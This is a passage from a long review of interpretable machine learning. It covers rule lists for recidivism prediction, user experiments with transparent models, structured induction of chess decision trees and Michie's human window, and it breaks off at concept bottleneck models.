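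The argument's weak point is the word "probably", because a set of accurate models can be enormous and contain no simple ones. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" whenever an odd number of twenty switches are on. A vast number of functions agree with this rule on 99% of the possible settings. But a decision tree that has checked only nineteen switches does no better than chance, so any tree with 99% accuracy needs about a million leaves. The argument needs a further reason to expect that the patterns in real data are not like this.

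CORELS can check whether a particular dataset has a readable model about as accurate as a black box. It does if the certified best list comes within ε of the best black box trained so far. If the list falls short, no other list made from the same conditions would have done better on the training data with the same penalty per rule. On the Broward records, the list comes within ε. The result on New York police stops is less clear. Angelino and colleagues used 29,595 records to predict whether officers would find a weapon on the person they searched. Logistic regression and two less readable methods found more of the weapons than the rule list did, but they also flagged more unarmed people. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition run by the company FICO, entrants were told to build a black box and explain it. One team submitted an additive model instead and won a prize, and Rudin reports no difference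 in performance between the readable models and the explained ones.

### Noise, and data other than tables

Noise in the outcomes helps to explain why the set is sometimes large. Suppose each recorded outcome has a probability ρ of being flipped at random. A model whose true error is *e* will then have a measured error of

*e*(1 − ρ) + (1 − *e*)ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)*e*

The first term on the left is the model's real mistakes that still count as mistakes in the records, and the second is its correct predictions that the flips make look wrong. The measured difference in error between any two models is therefore the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2ρ. With ρ = 0.3, models with true errors of 5% and 15% have measured errors of 32% and 36%. The gap shrinks from ten points to four, so with a margin of five points the worse model joins the Rashomon set, even though its true error is still 15%.

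Re-arrest is noisy in a similar sense. Two men of the same age with the same record look identical in the data, but they may differ in whether they offend and whether the police catch them. The better rankings in Lin and colleagues' experiment suggest that more detailed records would remove some of this noise. A Rashomon set that is large when models use only age and prior offences might be smaller when they use more facts about the same people.

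The set also depends on which model the others are compared with. Rudin suggests using the best boosted trees. An additive model within the margin of those trees may well fall outside it when compared with the tabular foundation models of 2026. In criminal justice, at least, the standard methods seem to perform similarly. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a review of studies that predict reoffending, found that logistic regression and random forests performed about equally well.

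Rudin's argument is weakest for photographs and text. No short rule about individual pixels would recognise a dog, and people rarely disagree about whether a photograph shows one, so there is little noise and a crude model would be noticeably less accurate than a good one. Text is noisier, since several words could often come next, but predicting the next word well takes far more facts about language and the world than a few rules can hold. For images, Rudin's group built networks that compare parts of a photograph with stored examples, and she reports that they are about as accurate as the networks they were based on. This shows that a large model can have some readable steps, which is a weaker result than finding a small model that does the same job.

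### Different reasons for the same person

A large Rashomon set makes it easier to find a readable model, but it also means that there are several to choose from. When Angelino and colleagues allowed CORELS to use only age and prior offences, it found a list with two rules:

1. If the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict re-arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is under 25 and has two or three prior offences, predict re-arrest.
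3. Otherwise, predict no re-arrest.

This list was also about as accurate as COMPAS. Both lists predict re-arrest for a man of 19 with two prior offences. The first does so because of his age and sex, regardless of his record, while the second does so because of his age and record, regardless of his sex. Each list faithfully describes its own calculation, but the argument his lawyer would need to contest the reason would depend on which list the court had happened to adopt.

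The lists can also predict different outcomes. For the man of 24 with three prior offences, the first list predicts no re-arrest, but the second rule here predicts re-arrest. The certificate does not show which list is right about him. In the ten rounds of testing, seven produced the original three rules or a close equivalent, and three produced a list with a fourth rule, which predicts re-arrest for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. Each list was optimal for its own training set, and any two of those sets shared eight-ninths of their records. The prediction for this man therefore depends on which tenth of the records was left out.

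Rudin sees the variety as an advantage because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them. That is reasonable for a hospital choosing a checklist, but in court somebody has to justify the choice of list as well as the prediction. Examining many good models together can show how much depends on that choice. *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* does this with 350 nearly optimal logistic regressions on the Broward data, to study how important race and five other facts are across them.

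### What the arrest records measure

The dispute about COMPAS began with race. As *Algorithmic fairness* recounts, ProPublica reported in 2016 that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher risk. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* adds that black defendants were 77% more likely to get a higher score for violent reoffending, even after controlling for age, sex, prior crimes and future reoffending. Rudin objects to the second finding because ProPublica's regression assumed linear effects, while COMPAS seems to treat age in a non-linear way. The race term may therefore only be making up for the regression's error in modelling age. Outsiders cannot check this directly because they cannot see the COMPAS formula.

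Anyone can read the rule list and see that it doesn't use race. When Angelino and colleagues included race among the possible inputs to CORELS, no optimal list used it. Yet the list wrongly predicts re-arrest for black defendants much more often than for white ones, as COMPAS does. Since its only inputs are age, sex and prior offences, the difference must come through those. Black defendants in the data were on average younger than white defendants and had more recorded crimes (4.4 against 2.6).

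The list does not show why the records differ. Movva (2021) argues in *Fairness Deconstructed* that much research on fair algorithms ignores problems with the underlying crime data. The records show whom the police arrested, not who committed a crime. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 released defendants, and 500 in each commit another crime. If the police catch 60% of the offenders in the first and 30% in the second, the records will show 300 re-arrests in one and 150 in the other. Recorded prior offences will be skewed in the same way, so the rule about more than three prior offences will pick out more people from the first neighbourhood, although people in both behave the same.

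Testing the list on held-back records would not reveal this, because the inputs and the outcomes are skewed in the same direction, which makes the rule look better at predicting crime than it is. Dropping race from the inputs would not help either, since the counts of past offences would still be skewed. Detecting the skew would require evidence that does not come from arrests, such as anonymous surveys in which people report their own offences.

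## Experiments on people using transparent models

A judge can work through a three-rule list in seconds, but seeing the rules may not improve her decisions. Advocates of readable models usually hope that users will rely on the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) tested these hopes in four experiments with 3,800 people. The researchers preregistered the experiments, filing their hypotheses before they collected the data.

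### Pricing apartments with a model's help

The researchers recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and asked them to predict the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. Every participant saw eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway. Most also had a linear model to help.

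One version of the model used only two facts, bathrooms and floor area, and the other used all eight. Some participants could see the coefficients, the numbers by which the model multiplies each fact, while others used the model as a black box. A fifth group had no model. The two-fact model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, so one more bathroom counted for as much as 350 square feet.

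Both versions accounted for 82% of the variation in prices. Apart from one apartment near the end, the researchers used only apartments for which both versions predicted the same price when rounded to the nearest $100,000. Differences between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model, not from how accurate it was.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and learned the true price after each one. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the price themselves. The table shows average differences in dollars for the first ten of the twelve, which had ordinary layouts.

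| Model shown | Between guess and model's prediction | Between own estimate and model's prediction | Between own estimate and true price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two facts, coefficients visible | 132,000 | 155,000 | 233,000 |
| Eight facts, coefficients visible | 261,000 | 164,000 | 248,000 |
| Two facts, black box | 206,000 | 144,000 | 232,000 |
| Eight facts, black box | 239,000 | 151,000 | 234,000 |
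| No model | – | – | 331,000 |

People could simulate the small model with visible coefficients much better than any other model. People who saw eight coefficients did worse than those who saw none, so showing the coefficients helped only when there were few of them.

The researchers had also expected people to stay closer to the predictions of the small visible model than to those of the large black box. People's predictions differed from the model's by $155,000 with the small visible model and $151,000 with the black box, which was not a significant difference. Following the model more closely would have helped, since its predictions were more accurate on average than the participants' own. People reported slightly more confidence in the small visible model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they didn't follow it more closely.

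The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a large mistake. One was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The other was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, so it overprices such an apartment. Seeing how the model worked made people more likely to accept a price that was too high. The two groups who could see the coefficients estimated the invented apartment's price at $1.48 million and $1.38 million on average, while the black-box groups estimated it at $1.36 million and $1.25 million.

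An invented apartment has no true price, so this result depends on the researchers' judgement that the model's figure was too high. The real apartment provides a partial check on that judgement. People who saw the model's coefficients made larger errors in pricing it than people who saw a black box, and people with no model did better than people with one.

For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 750 new participants and divided the prices by ten, in case New York's prices had confused people. The results were nearly the same. The average error in guessing the model's prediction was $12,000 for the small visible model and between $20,000 and $26,000 for the others. On the invented apartment, the groups who saw coefficients again gave higher prices than the black-box groups. The small difference in confidence was no longer significant.

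### Why visible coefficients might hide a mistake

The third experiment used a different measure of how far people follow a model. A thousand new participants first priced all twelve apartments without help, then saw the model and revised their estimates. If *u*₁ is the first estimate, *u*₂ the revised one and *m* the model's prediction, the weight of advice is

|*u*₂ − *u*₁| / |*m* − *u*₁|

Someone who first guesses $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and moves halfway, to $1.2 million, has a weight of advice of 0.5. This measure distinguishes people who moved toward the model's prediction from people whose first guess was already close to it. Weight of advice also did not differ significantly between the small visible model and the large black box. Relabelling the black box as a "Human Expert" made no significant difference either.

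But in the third experiment, the people who saw coefficients were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes. One of two reasons Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest for the change is information overload. Coefficients on the screen may draw attention away from the apartment, but here everyone had already looked at each apartment before any coefficients appeared.

The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people gave their own estimate while their guess of the model's prediction was still on the screen. Those who saw the small transparent model could guess its inflated price fairly well, and may then have stayed near it. Those with a black box wrongly assumed the model would adjust for the strange layout, so they guessed a lower price, which was a better anchor for their own estimate.

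The fourth experiment had 800 participants and used only the two-fact model. It removed the guessing step and with it this source of anchoring. Half the participants saw a warning that certain apartments had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The table gives the average estimates for the invented apartment and for an even stranger one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

| | 726 square feet | 350 square feet |
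|---|---|---|
| Coefficients visible, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Black box, no warning | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Coefficients visible, warning | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Black box, warning | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Again, people who saw coefficients stayed closer to the inflated price when they got no warning, so the effect doesn't depend on people anchoring to their own guesses. With the warning, there was no significant difference between the visible model and the black box for either apartment.

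This fits information overload, but it doesn't rule out other causes. The warning pointed out the odd layout and asked people to take it into account, so it could also have helped someone who had noticed the three bathrooms but believed the stated value of $350,000 per bathroom. Two coefficients are also not much to take in. If the amount of detail were the problem, people should have corrected the mistake less well with eight coefficients than with two, but the researchers saw no strong effect of the number of facts on how well people corrected it. They did not record what participants looked at or how they reasoned, so the cause is still uncertain. The effect is well supported, since it appeared in three of the four experiments.

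### What slows readers down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, studied which kinds of added complexity make a set of if-then rules harder to use. The rules were about the food or medicine that would suit imaginary aliens, so that participants would not rely on what they already knew. One rule recommended dairy or vegetables for an alien who was calm, or who was grumpy when it rained.

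The researchers recruited 900 people for six experiments and analysed the 367 who did well enough on practice questions. Among correct answers, each newly defined concept added about six seconds to response time. Each extra line added about one second and each extra item in a rule's conclusion added about two, but these effects were statistically significant in only one of the two settings. Repeating the same condition in several rules had no significant effect.

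A rule-writer can define a concept once and then refer to it by name, or write out its conditions each time. Lage and colleagues expected names to save time, but people took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the rules used them, perhaps because the separate definitions made the rules harder to scan. Designers who shorten a model by inventing intermediate concepts may therefore make it slower to use. The effect may not apply to familiar concepts, since a doctor already knows what "high blood pressure" means, whereas these participants had to look up the aliens' concepts.

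No kind of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed, and they think any difficulty therefore showed up as extra time. But people were slower and less accurate when they had to decide whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer than when they only had to apply the rules. Weld and Bansal's definition of intelligibility requires being able to predict the effect of such a change, and a refused loan applicant who wants to know what to change needs the same skill.

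*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) reviews earlier studies that seem to conflict about whether people understand smaller models better. Studies that measured speed and accuracy mostly favoured small models, but when Allahyari and Lavesson asked people how understandable various models were, they rated larger ones higher. A short rule can be easy to apply and still seem to leave out too much. The review points out that most of the speed and accuracy studies tested whether people could follow a model's form, while Allahyari and Lavesson took users' prior knowledge into account.

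### Misreading a decision tree

People can also follow every step of a model and draw the wrong conclusion from it. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiment cited by Sokol and Vogt, in which people took the root of a decision tree for its most important feature. The experiment compared two readable and two black-box types of model that predicted which Portuguese students were at risk of failing and estimated house values in King County, Washington. Participants saw the record of a student or a house and predicted the model's output. In a second exercise, they also saw the output and named the feature that had contributed most to it.

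The root can be the wrong answer. Suppose a tree first checks whether a student has missed many classes. Both branches then check whether he failed his last exam, and if he did, the tree predicts that he is at risk. Only students who passed go on to further checks, which differ between the branches. For a student who failed, the prediction is the same however many classes he missed, so the exam decided it. A reader can see this only by comparing the two branches. Many of Bell and colleagues' participants still chose the root, despite detailed instructions about the diagram and about what makes a feature important.

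Overall, people's understanding of the readable models and the black boxes did not differ significantly, and people using black boxes got the best scores on both tasks. Bell and colleagues conclude that people can learn what a model does without knowing how it works. That is a fair reading of the two tasks, but they don't test Rudin's main objection, which was that explanations of black boxes can be false. Someone can score well on both tasks without being able to tell whether the explanation they were given is true.

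### Professionals and higher stakes

Most of these participants were members of the public doing a short online task. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* that such results do not carry over to real use, so tests need the real task, real data and people who do the job. They class predicting house prices as an unrealistic task and Bell and colleagues' participants as stand-ins for real users. An experienced valuer, for example, would presumably notice without a warning that three bathrooms are unusual in a one-bedroom apartment.

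Their own experiment measured the share of possible revenue that three professional fraud analysts would lose through wrong decisions on real purchases from an online shop. With the purchase details and a risk score, the loss was 8.9%. When the analysts also saw explanations of the score, it was between 9.7% and 11.6%, depending on the method. With "explanations" that listed randomly picked features, it was 9.0%. An earlier study with the same three analysts had found that explanations improved accuracy, but half of its purchases were fraudulent, against 15% in practice, and it counted every mistake equally. The sample was small and the explanations were post hoc, so the experiment provides little evidence about transparent models. It does show that experts don't necessarily benefit from explanations.

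Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*, asked 186 people, only two of whom had been professional soldiers, to play soldiers at a checkpoint and decide whether each approaching vehicle was a suicide attack. One group learned a short tree, which first classifies any vehicle with several people in it as civilian. Of the remaining vehicles, it classifies those that fail to slow down or stop as hostile. It classifies the rest as hostile only if there is some other sign of a threat. Other groups learned either a full tree or a risk table, both of which gave the same answers as the short tree but listed all eight possible situations.

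The short tree was easier to learn and use. People who had it made mistakes on 10.1% of vehicles, compared with 12.6% for the full tree and 13.1% for the table. About 15 minutes later, 94% of them could reproduce their model perfectly from memory, compared with 79% and 48% in the other groups. Keller and colleagues call all the effects large in their abstract, but most of the effect sizes they report for learning speed and errors are small or medium.

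These results are consistent with the finding that people simulate small visible models well. The experiment didn't test whether people notice when a model is wrong, because it counted any departure from the model as an error. A soldier with seconds to decide may need to follow a good rule this closely, but someone must have checked the rule beforehand.

Studies of clinicians have mostly compared ways of presenting an explanation. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (2026), 22 clinicians diagnosed lung disease in a simulation with help from a chatbot. Decision trees required the least mental effort and clinicians trusted highlighted text most, but the format had no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy. With so few clinicians, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023), professionals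 who agreed with a tool's recommendation took a median of 38 seconds to decide with an explanation and 48 seconds without one. The study attributes the quicker decisions to over-reliance, but a good explanation could also save time by making a sound recommendation easier to check.

### Whether laypeople are a fair test

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues accept that their results might differ with experts, other models or other fields. Their participants practised on three to ten apartments and earned at most $2.50, whereas a doctor might use the same risk model for years and would also have information about patients that the model does not include.

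Lack of training cannot by itself explain the third finding, however. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so those who saw a black box were as inexperienced as those who saw coefficients, yet the black-box group corrected the mistake better. Expertise could plausibly remove the difference, as the warning did, because an expert already knows which cases are strange, but none of these experiments tested this. There is also some evidence that specialists trust readable models too much. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists over-trusted and misused two interpretability tools, one of which fits additive models like the one for pneumonia. Some tools also have lay users, such as defendants reading a rule list, who have no more training in statistics than the people who priced the apartments.

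A more serious limit is that all the apartment experiments tested people who were using a model on one case after another. Caruana and colleagues found the asthma problem by examining the model itself, not while treating a patient. Similarly, when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their experiments, they saw from the coefficients that the model overvalued bathrooms and invented an apartment to exploit this, which would have been harder with a black box. Showing participants the same coefficients made them less likely to notice the fault. A hospital could therefore have experts study a model's curves before anyone uses it, and show the doctor on the ward only the score unless she asks for more. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding the workings by default and asking users for their own estimate before they see the model's, but they have not tested either as a working practice.

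## A correct chess decision tree that experts could not understand

Experts need to understand a model to check it before anyone uses it. In the 1980s Donald Michie, who had led research on machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, described a decision tree for a chess endgame that gave the right result for every position and ran efficiently. Chess experts could not make sense of any part of it, and Michie called their experience "just a total blackout", as quoted in Gaines's *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs*.

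The experts could see every test in the tree, and anyone who could answer those tests for a position could follow the path to the result. The tree was accurate and the path faithfully explained the result, but the experts still could not understand the tree.

### How ID3 builds a tree

The tree came from ID3, an algorithm by the Australian computer scientist Ross Quinlan. In *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, Michie (1985) recounts that in 1978 he gave a Stanford class a problem he thought too complex to program conventionally. Quinlan, visiting from Sydney, solved it by extending an algorithm that the psychologist Earl Hunt had published in the 1960s.

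ID3 learns from examples, each of which lists the values of some attributes and the correct answer. *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (Shapiro, 1983), an Edinburgh doctoral thesis, illustrates this with the decision whether to use an umbrella. The attributes are the weather (wet, dry or blustery), whether you are sheltered, and whether you are already soaked, which give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible situations. You should use the umbrella in only one of them, when it is wet and you are neither sheltered nor soaked.

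The algorithm puts at the root whichever attribute leaves the least uncertainty about the answer. Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, measures uncertainty by entropy. If a share *p* of the situations in a group have one answer and the rest have the other, the entropy of the group in bits is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This is 0 when every situation has the same answer and 1 when they split evenly. For all twelve situations, *p* is 1/12 and *H* is 0.41. Knowing the weather settles the eight dry or blustery situations. One of the four wet ones calls for an umbrella, so their entropy is 0.81, and the average over all twelve is 4/12 × 0.81 = 0.27. Knowing about shelter settles only six situations and leaves an average of 0.33, as does knowing whether you are soaked. ID3 therefore tests the weather first. Among the wet situations, the other two attributes are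 equally useful, and ID3 breaks the tie by taking the one that the user listed first. The finished tree tests the weather, then shelter, then whether you are soaked.

When the file of examples is large, ID3 builds a tree from a small sample and checks it against the rest. It then adds some of the cases the tree got wrong to the sample and builds a new tree, repeating this until no errors remain. In a small enough chess endgame, a computer can work out the true result of every legal position, so the file can cover them all and a tree that fits it is correct for every position. This process fails only when two cases have the same attribute values but different results, as with the re-arrest records, and somebody then has to add or change an attribute.

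Choosing tests by entropy keeps trees small, but it takes no account of whether a chess player would ask the questions in that order. The questions probably came from players. Gaines does not name the endgame whose tree the experts could not understand, but he reports that Quinlan got the attributes for his chess studies by interviewing experts. Michie wrote in 1985 that he knew of no source for such attributes except a specialist in the field. The experts were therefore almost certainly familiar with the questions but could not make sense of how they were arranged.

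### Nine small trees

Shapiro wanted rules that a person could both understand and apply mentally. His main test was an endgame in which White has a king and a pawn, Black has a king and a rook, and White is to move. The pawn stands on a7, one step from the far edge, where it can become a queen. White can force a win in 129,825 of the 209,718 legal positions of this kind. None of the chess books Shapiro consulted discussed this ending.

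He and his collaborators described each position by 36 attributes, such as whether White's king is in check. Many positions have the same values for all 36, so the 209,718 positions reduce to 3,196 distinct descriptions.

ID3 can learn one large tree from those descriptions. Shapiro's alternative, called structured induction, starts with people dividing the problem. They list the few facts that matter most for the result. A fact becomes an attribute if a programmer can easily write code to check it. Otherwise it becomes a subproblem, which they divide in the same way. ID3 then learns a small tree for each subproblem, from the bottom up, and each finished tree serves as a single named attribute in the tree above it. Shapiro limited each tree to seven attributes and tried to keep the code for each attribute to a screenful. When one attribute grew to 55 lines of code, he made it a subproblem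 with its own tree.

This gave nine trees on four levels. The top tree works like the rule lists for re-arrest, in that the first test answered "yes" decides how the position is classified.

| Test, in order | Result if yes | Positions settled |
|---|---|---|
| Can White safely capture the rook? | Win | 21,391 |
| Can Black exploit a simple delay to the pawn's promotion? | No win | 43,663 |
| Does a black piece control the promotion square? | No win | 36,081 |
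| Is White in stalemate? | No win | 48 |
| Does Black threaten a delayed skewer? | No win | 101 |
| None of these | Win | 108,434 |

(In a skewer, the rook attacks the king along a line, and when the king steps aside the rook takes the piece behind it.)

Suppose White has a king on g8 and a pawn on a7, and Black has a king on c7 and a rook on d4. If White promotes the pawn to a queen on a8, Black moves the rook to d8, where it attacks both the queen and the white king. If the queen takes the rook, the black king takes the queen, and if the white king moves away, the rook takes the queen, so White cannot win either way.

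Shapiro's program explains this result by printing text attached to the tests it has run. The shortest explanation is that the black king controls the square where the rook will attack, so Black has a double attack, which delays promotion, so White has not won. The explanation is faithful because it reports the tests that produced the answer. Danny Kopec, a US national master who helped Shapiro, preferred this version to longer ones that also listed tests that did not affect the result.

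Shapiro made the first division of the problem with two graduate students, and he describes all three as far from expert at the full game. After four weeks and 101 examples, their rules were wrong on 1,918 positions, or 0.9%. Kopec then supplied positions meant to make the rules fail, and over six more weeks the errors fell to 227, then 69, then 15. Shapiro did not have a complete table of results to check against until that stage. He used the printed explanations to find which test had gone wrong, and corrected the last 15 errors in under two hours. The comparison also exposed a mistake in the table, which counted a stalemate as a win for White.

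### Equally correct, but harder to read

Shapiro also had ID3 learn from all the attributes at once, without dividing the problem into subproblems. He varied the settings to produce 50 such trees.

| | Structured | Unstructured |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trees | 9 | 1 |
| Total nodes | 108 | 95.6 on average |
| Examples needed | 61 | About 175 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |

The unstructured trees were slightly smaller and took 15.5% less computation to run on average, so the number of nodes cannot explain why Shapiro found them so much harder to understand. The arrangement of the nodes is a more likely explanation. In his small trees, nearly every test either gives the answer or leads to the next test in a single line, and a reader can deal with one subproblem at a time. He suggested from his results that people can process decision trees that are linear and no more than about seven tests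 long.

The division into subproblems also carried information that ID3 could use. Shapiro gave ID3 the 61 examples that had been enough for the nine small trees, but left out the division. The 66 resulting trees were right on an average of only 72% of positions, compared with 62% for always predicting a win. The entropy of the results is 0.959 bits per position, and these trees removed 0.151 bits. Shapiro attributed the remaining 0.808 bits, or 84%, to the structure that people had supplied. He acknowledged that ID3 itself might account for part of the shortfall, because it may perform poorly with 36 attributes at once and few examples.

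There is much less evidence on readability. Shapiro rated the products of his methods "poor", "good" or "excellent" but did not test whether players could use them. Kopec, the master who commented on the explanations, had helped to build the rules.

Shapiro also found that the structured rules could give reasons an expert would not. The experts had supplied an attribute for checkmate, but ID3 dropped it because other tests already gave the right result for every such position. In one position where White was in checkmate, the rules reported no win, giving as the reason a delay caused by the white king on a8. The result was correct and the explanation was faithful, but any chess player would have said that the game was over. Shapiro thought that positions should get the right result for the right reason, and proposed letting experts insist that certain tests appear in a rule. This explanation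 would briefly puzzle a player, whereas an unstructured tree might puzzle them at every step.

### The human window

Michie had a general account of what such programs lacked. In *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, van Emden and Vellino explain it using the chess ending of king and queen against king and rook. At one extreme, a program can store the best move for every position in a table of about four million entries. At the other, it can store only the rules of chess and search through all the moves and replies to the end of the game. Programs in between mix memory with calculation in different proportions.

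A person could look up a position in the table and find a good move, but would not learn why the move is good. The search program is easy to understand, but it looks too many moves ahead for anyone to carry out mentally. People may be able to both understand and carry out programs nearer the middle, and Michie called this overlap the human window. The tree behind the blackout seems to fall outside the window on the same side as the table, because people could follow it without understanding it.

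In 1977, at a conference in Toronto, two International Masters tried to win this ending with the queen against a table built by Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories. Masters can ordinarily win it against any human opponent, but these two failed repeatedly. They wanted to know the main ideas behind the defence, but Thompson could not explain them, and the table contained only positions and moves, with no goals or themes.

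Ordinary engineering can produce programs that people can't understand, because unreadable programs are often more efficient. Michie (1982) reported that on one chess problem, Quinlan's best hand-written program was about 30% less efficient than the tree ID3 produced. On a more complex problem, the difference rose to 400%.

Michie thought such programs dangerous wherever people have to supervise them. Shapiro's example is a rolling mill at the Hoogovens steelworks, where productivity dropped abruptly in 1975 after the company installed a highly automated control system. An 18-month study found that the operators did not fully understand the control programs. According to van Emden and Vellino, the operators were tempted to intervene when the system was running well, and once they had learned to hold back, they failed to intervene when they should have. Productivity fell below that of mills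 with traditional controls. The study recommended displays that would help operators predict the system's behaviour and understand its decisions.

Shapiro observed that similar mistakes could kill people in an air traffic control centre or a nuclear power station, but that refusing to automate might kill people too. In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) wanted rules for such systems that both computers and people could interpret.

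Hoogovens supports Michie's worry, but it is a single case. Nobody ran the same mill with a controller the operators could follow. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' later experiments on apartment prices suggest that a readable controller might not have been enough, since people who saw a simple model's coefficients were often worse at correcting its mistakes. The operators would have needed to recognise unusual conditions as well as understand the program.

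### Learning the ending without the experts' structure

In 1995 Gaines challenged Shapiro's conclusion. He thought Shapiro's nine trees were still fairly difficult to understand, and incomprehensible when combined into one. He blamed the notation, because a decision tree often has to repeat the same tests on several branches, which makes a simple idea look complicated.

Gaines instead used what he called exception directed acyclic graphs (EDAGs). An EDAG starts with a default answer and gives the conditions under which a different answer replaces it. Those conditions can have exceptions of their own. In a small rook-against-knight problem with 647 cases, the default answer "safe" covers 613, and a few linked conditions pick out the other 34. The ID3 tree for the same problem spreads those conditions over many branches.

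For Shapiro's ending, Gaines first replaced each of the nine trees with an exception graph and merged the graphs into one. He then ran his learning program, Induct, on the 3,196 descriptions without telling it about the nine subproblems. The two resulting graphs had much the same structure at the top. Induct grouped together most of the conditions that the experts had placed under the delayed skewer. It also added the condition that White's king must not be in check, which Gaines thought the experts had probably intended. The graphs differed more in 53 rare descriptions, which he wanted chess experts to examine.

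If Gaines is right, people do not have to divide this problem by hand to get a compact solution, because a program with a better notation can find a similar division. Stephen Muggleton's earlier program, Duce, found a correct division into 13 subproblems under a person's control, but its solution was much less compact, with 553 rules. Gaines did not test whether chess players could understand the learned graph, so his judgement that it is comprehensible is no better supported than Shapiro's judgement of his own trees.

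Induct still worked with the 36 attributes, and Gaines acknowledged that they contained the experts' knowledge. He suggested that the attributes may themselves structure the problem, since the ones an expert was considering showed which subproblem she was working on. For example, only someone thinking about skewers would ask whether the white king is one square from the relevant edge.

Human-designed attributes are not enough to make a model readable, since the unstructured trees used them too. We don't know whether they are necessary, because neither Shapiro nor Gaines tried to learn a readable solution from the piece locations alone. Such a solution would need another source of concepts. In 1988, Michie and Hayes-Michie reported progress on getting programs to design the starting concepts, which people had designed until then.

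They wanted this because some endings may have no human concepts to borrow. They sent thirteen grandmasters a long solution to the ending of king and two bishops against king and queen, and asked them to divide it into phases. Only three replied, and all three asked that their comments not be used publicly. For such problems, they hoped a program would invent concepts and then teach them to people. Researchers have since taught grandmasters concepts from the chess network AlphaZero.

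### Testing whether a learned rule teaches people

There were early signs that people could learn from machine-made rules. Michie describes a program that learned to diagnose 19 soybean diseases from 307 cases. It misdiagnosed one of 376 new plants, while rules supplied by the plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen were 83% accurate. Jacobsen improved his rules until they reached 93%, then gave up and adopted the program's rules as his own reference material. Shapiro also learned from his project. He knew nothing about the pawn ending when he started, and by the end he could discuss it with Kopec as an equal. But he had spent months building the rules, and someone who was only given them might not learn as much.

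Michie later turned this idea into a standard for machine learning. A weak learner improves its predictions with more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner can also teach its rule to people, who then perform better than if they had studied the same data alone. The standard measures people's performance instead of relying on an expert's opinion about readability.

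Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) applied it in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, using inductive logic programming, a method that learns rules about relations between things, such as "X is a parent of Y". In one experiment, people could not work out the rule for a relation from examples, but they could apply it correctly after seeing the version that the program had learned. When rules included intermediate concepts that the program had invented, people's understanding depended on whether those concepts had meaningful names and how complex the rules were. Shapiro's subproblems had meaningful names from the start because people had proposed them.

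A learned rule can also make people worse at a task. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2021) taught people a disguised version of noughts and crosses. They measured the effect of a rule as

effect = (performance of people who see the rule) − (performance of people who learn without it)

A negative value means the rule did harm. Ai and colleagues predicted the sign from what they call the cognitive window: the rule must be simple enough for a person to learn, and carrying it out must take less mental effort than solving the problem without it. These limits roughly correspond to Michie's two requirements, that people can understand a program and that they can carry it out. People who saw a rule did significantly better than people who learned by themselves if the rule was within the window, and significantly worse if it was outside. All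 the rules were correct and fully visible, so neither property guaranteed that a rule would help.

These were small games and classification tasks, and the people were beginners. A rule that would overwhelm a novice might fall inside the window for a chess master. The order of teaching also matters. In *Explanatory Machine Learning for Sequential Human Teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2023) taught beginners a method for sorting items into order, and found that people understood it better when simpler concepts came first. Shapiro's nine trees have a natural teaching order, from the bottom level to the top, but an unstructured tree has no obvious starting point.

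## Image classifiers that reason through named concepts or stored examples

The chess trees used attributes that people supplied and a programmer could write code to check. But nobody can write code that reliably checks whether a photographed bird has a black wing, because the wing's pixels change with pose and light. A neural network has to learn to recognise the wing, and people can't follow how it does so. Researchers have tried two ways of making the rest of the classifier's calculation readable. A concept bottleneck model reduces the image to scores for named concepts and uses only those scores to choose a label. A prototype network compares parts of the image with stored parts of training images.

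### From image to concepts to label

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) splits the classifier into two functions. The first, *g*, turns an image *x* into a score for each of *k* concepts, and the second, *f*, turns the scores into a label. The prediction is *f*(*g*(*x*)), so it depends on the image only through the concept scores. Training requires people to supply both the correct label *y* and the true value *c*ⱼ of every concept.

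One way to train the model is to fit both functions together by minimising, over all training images,

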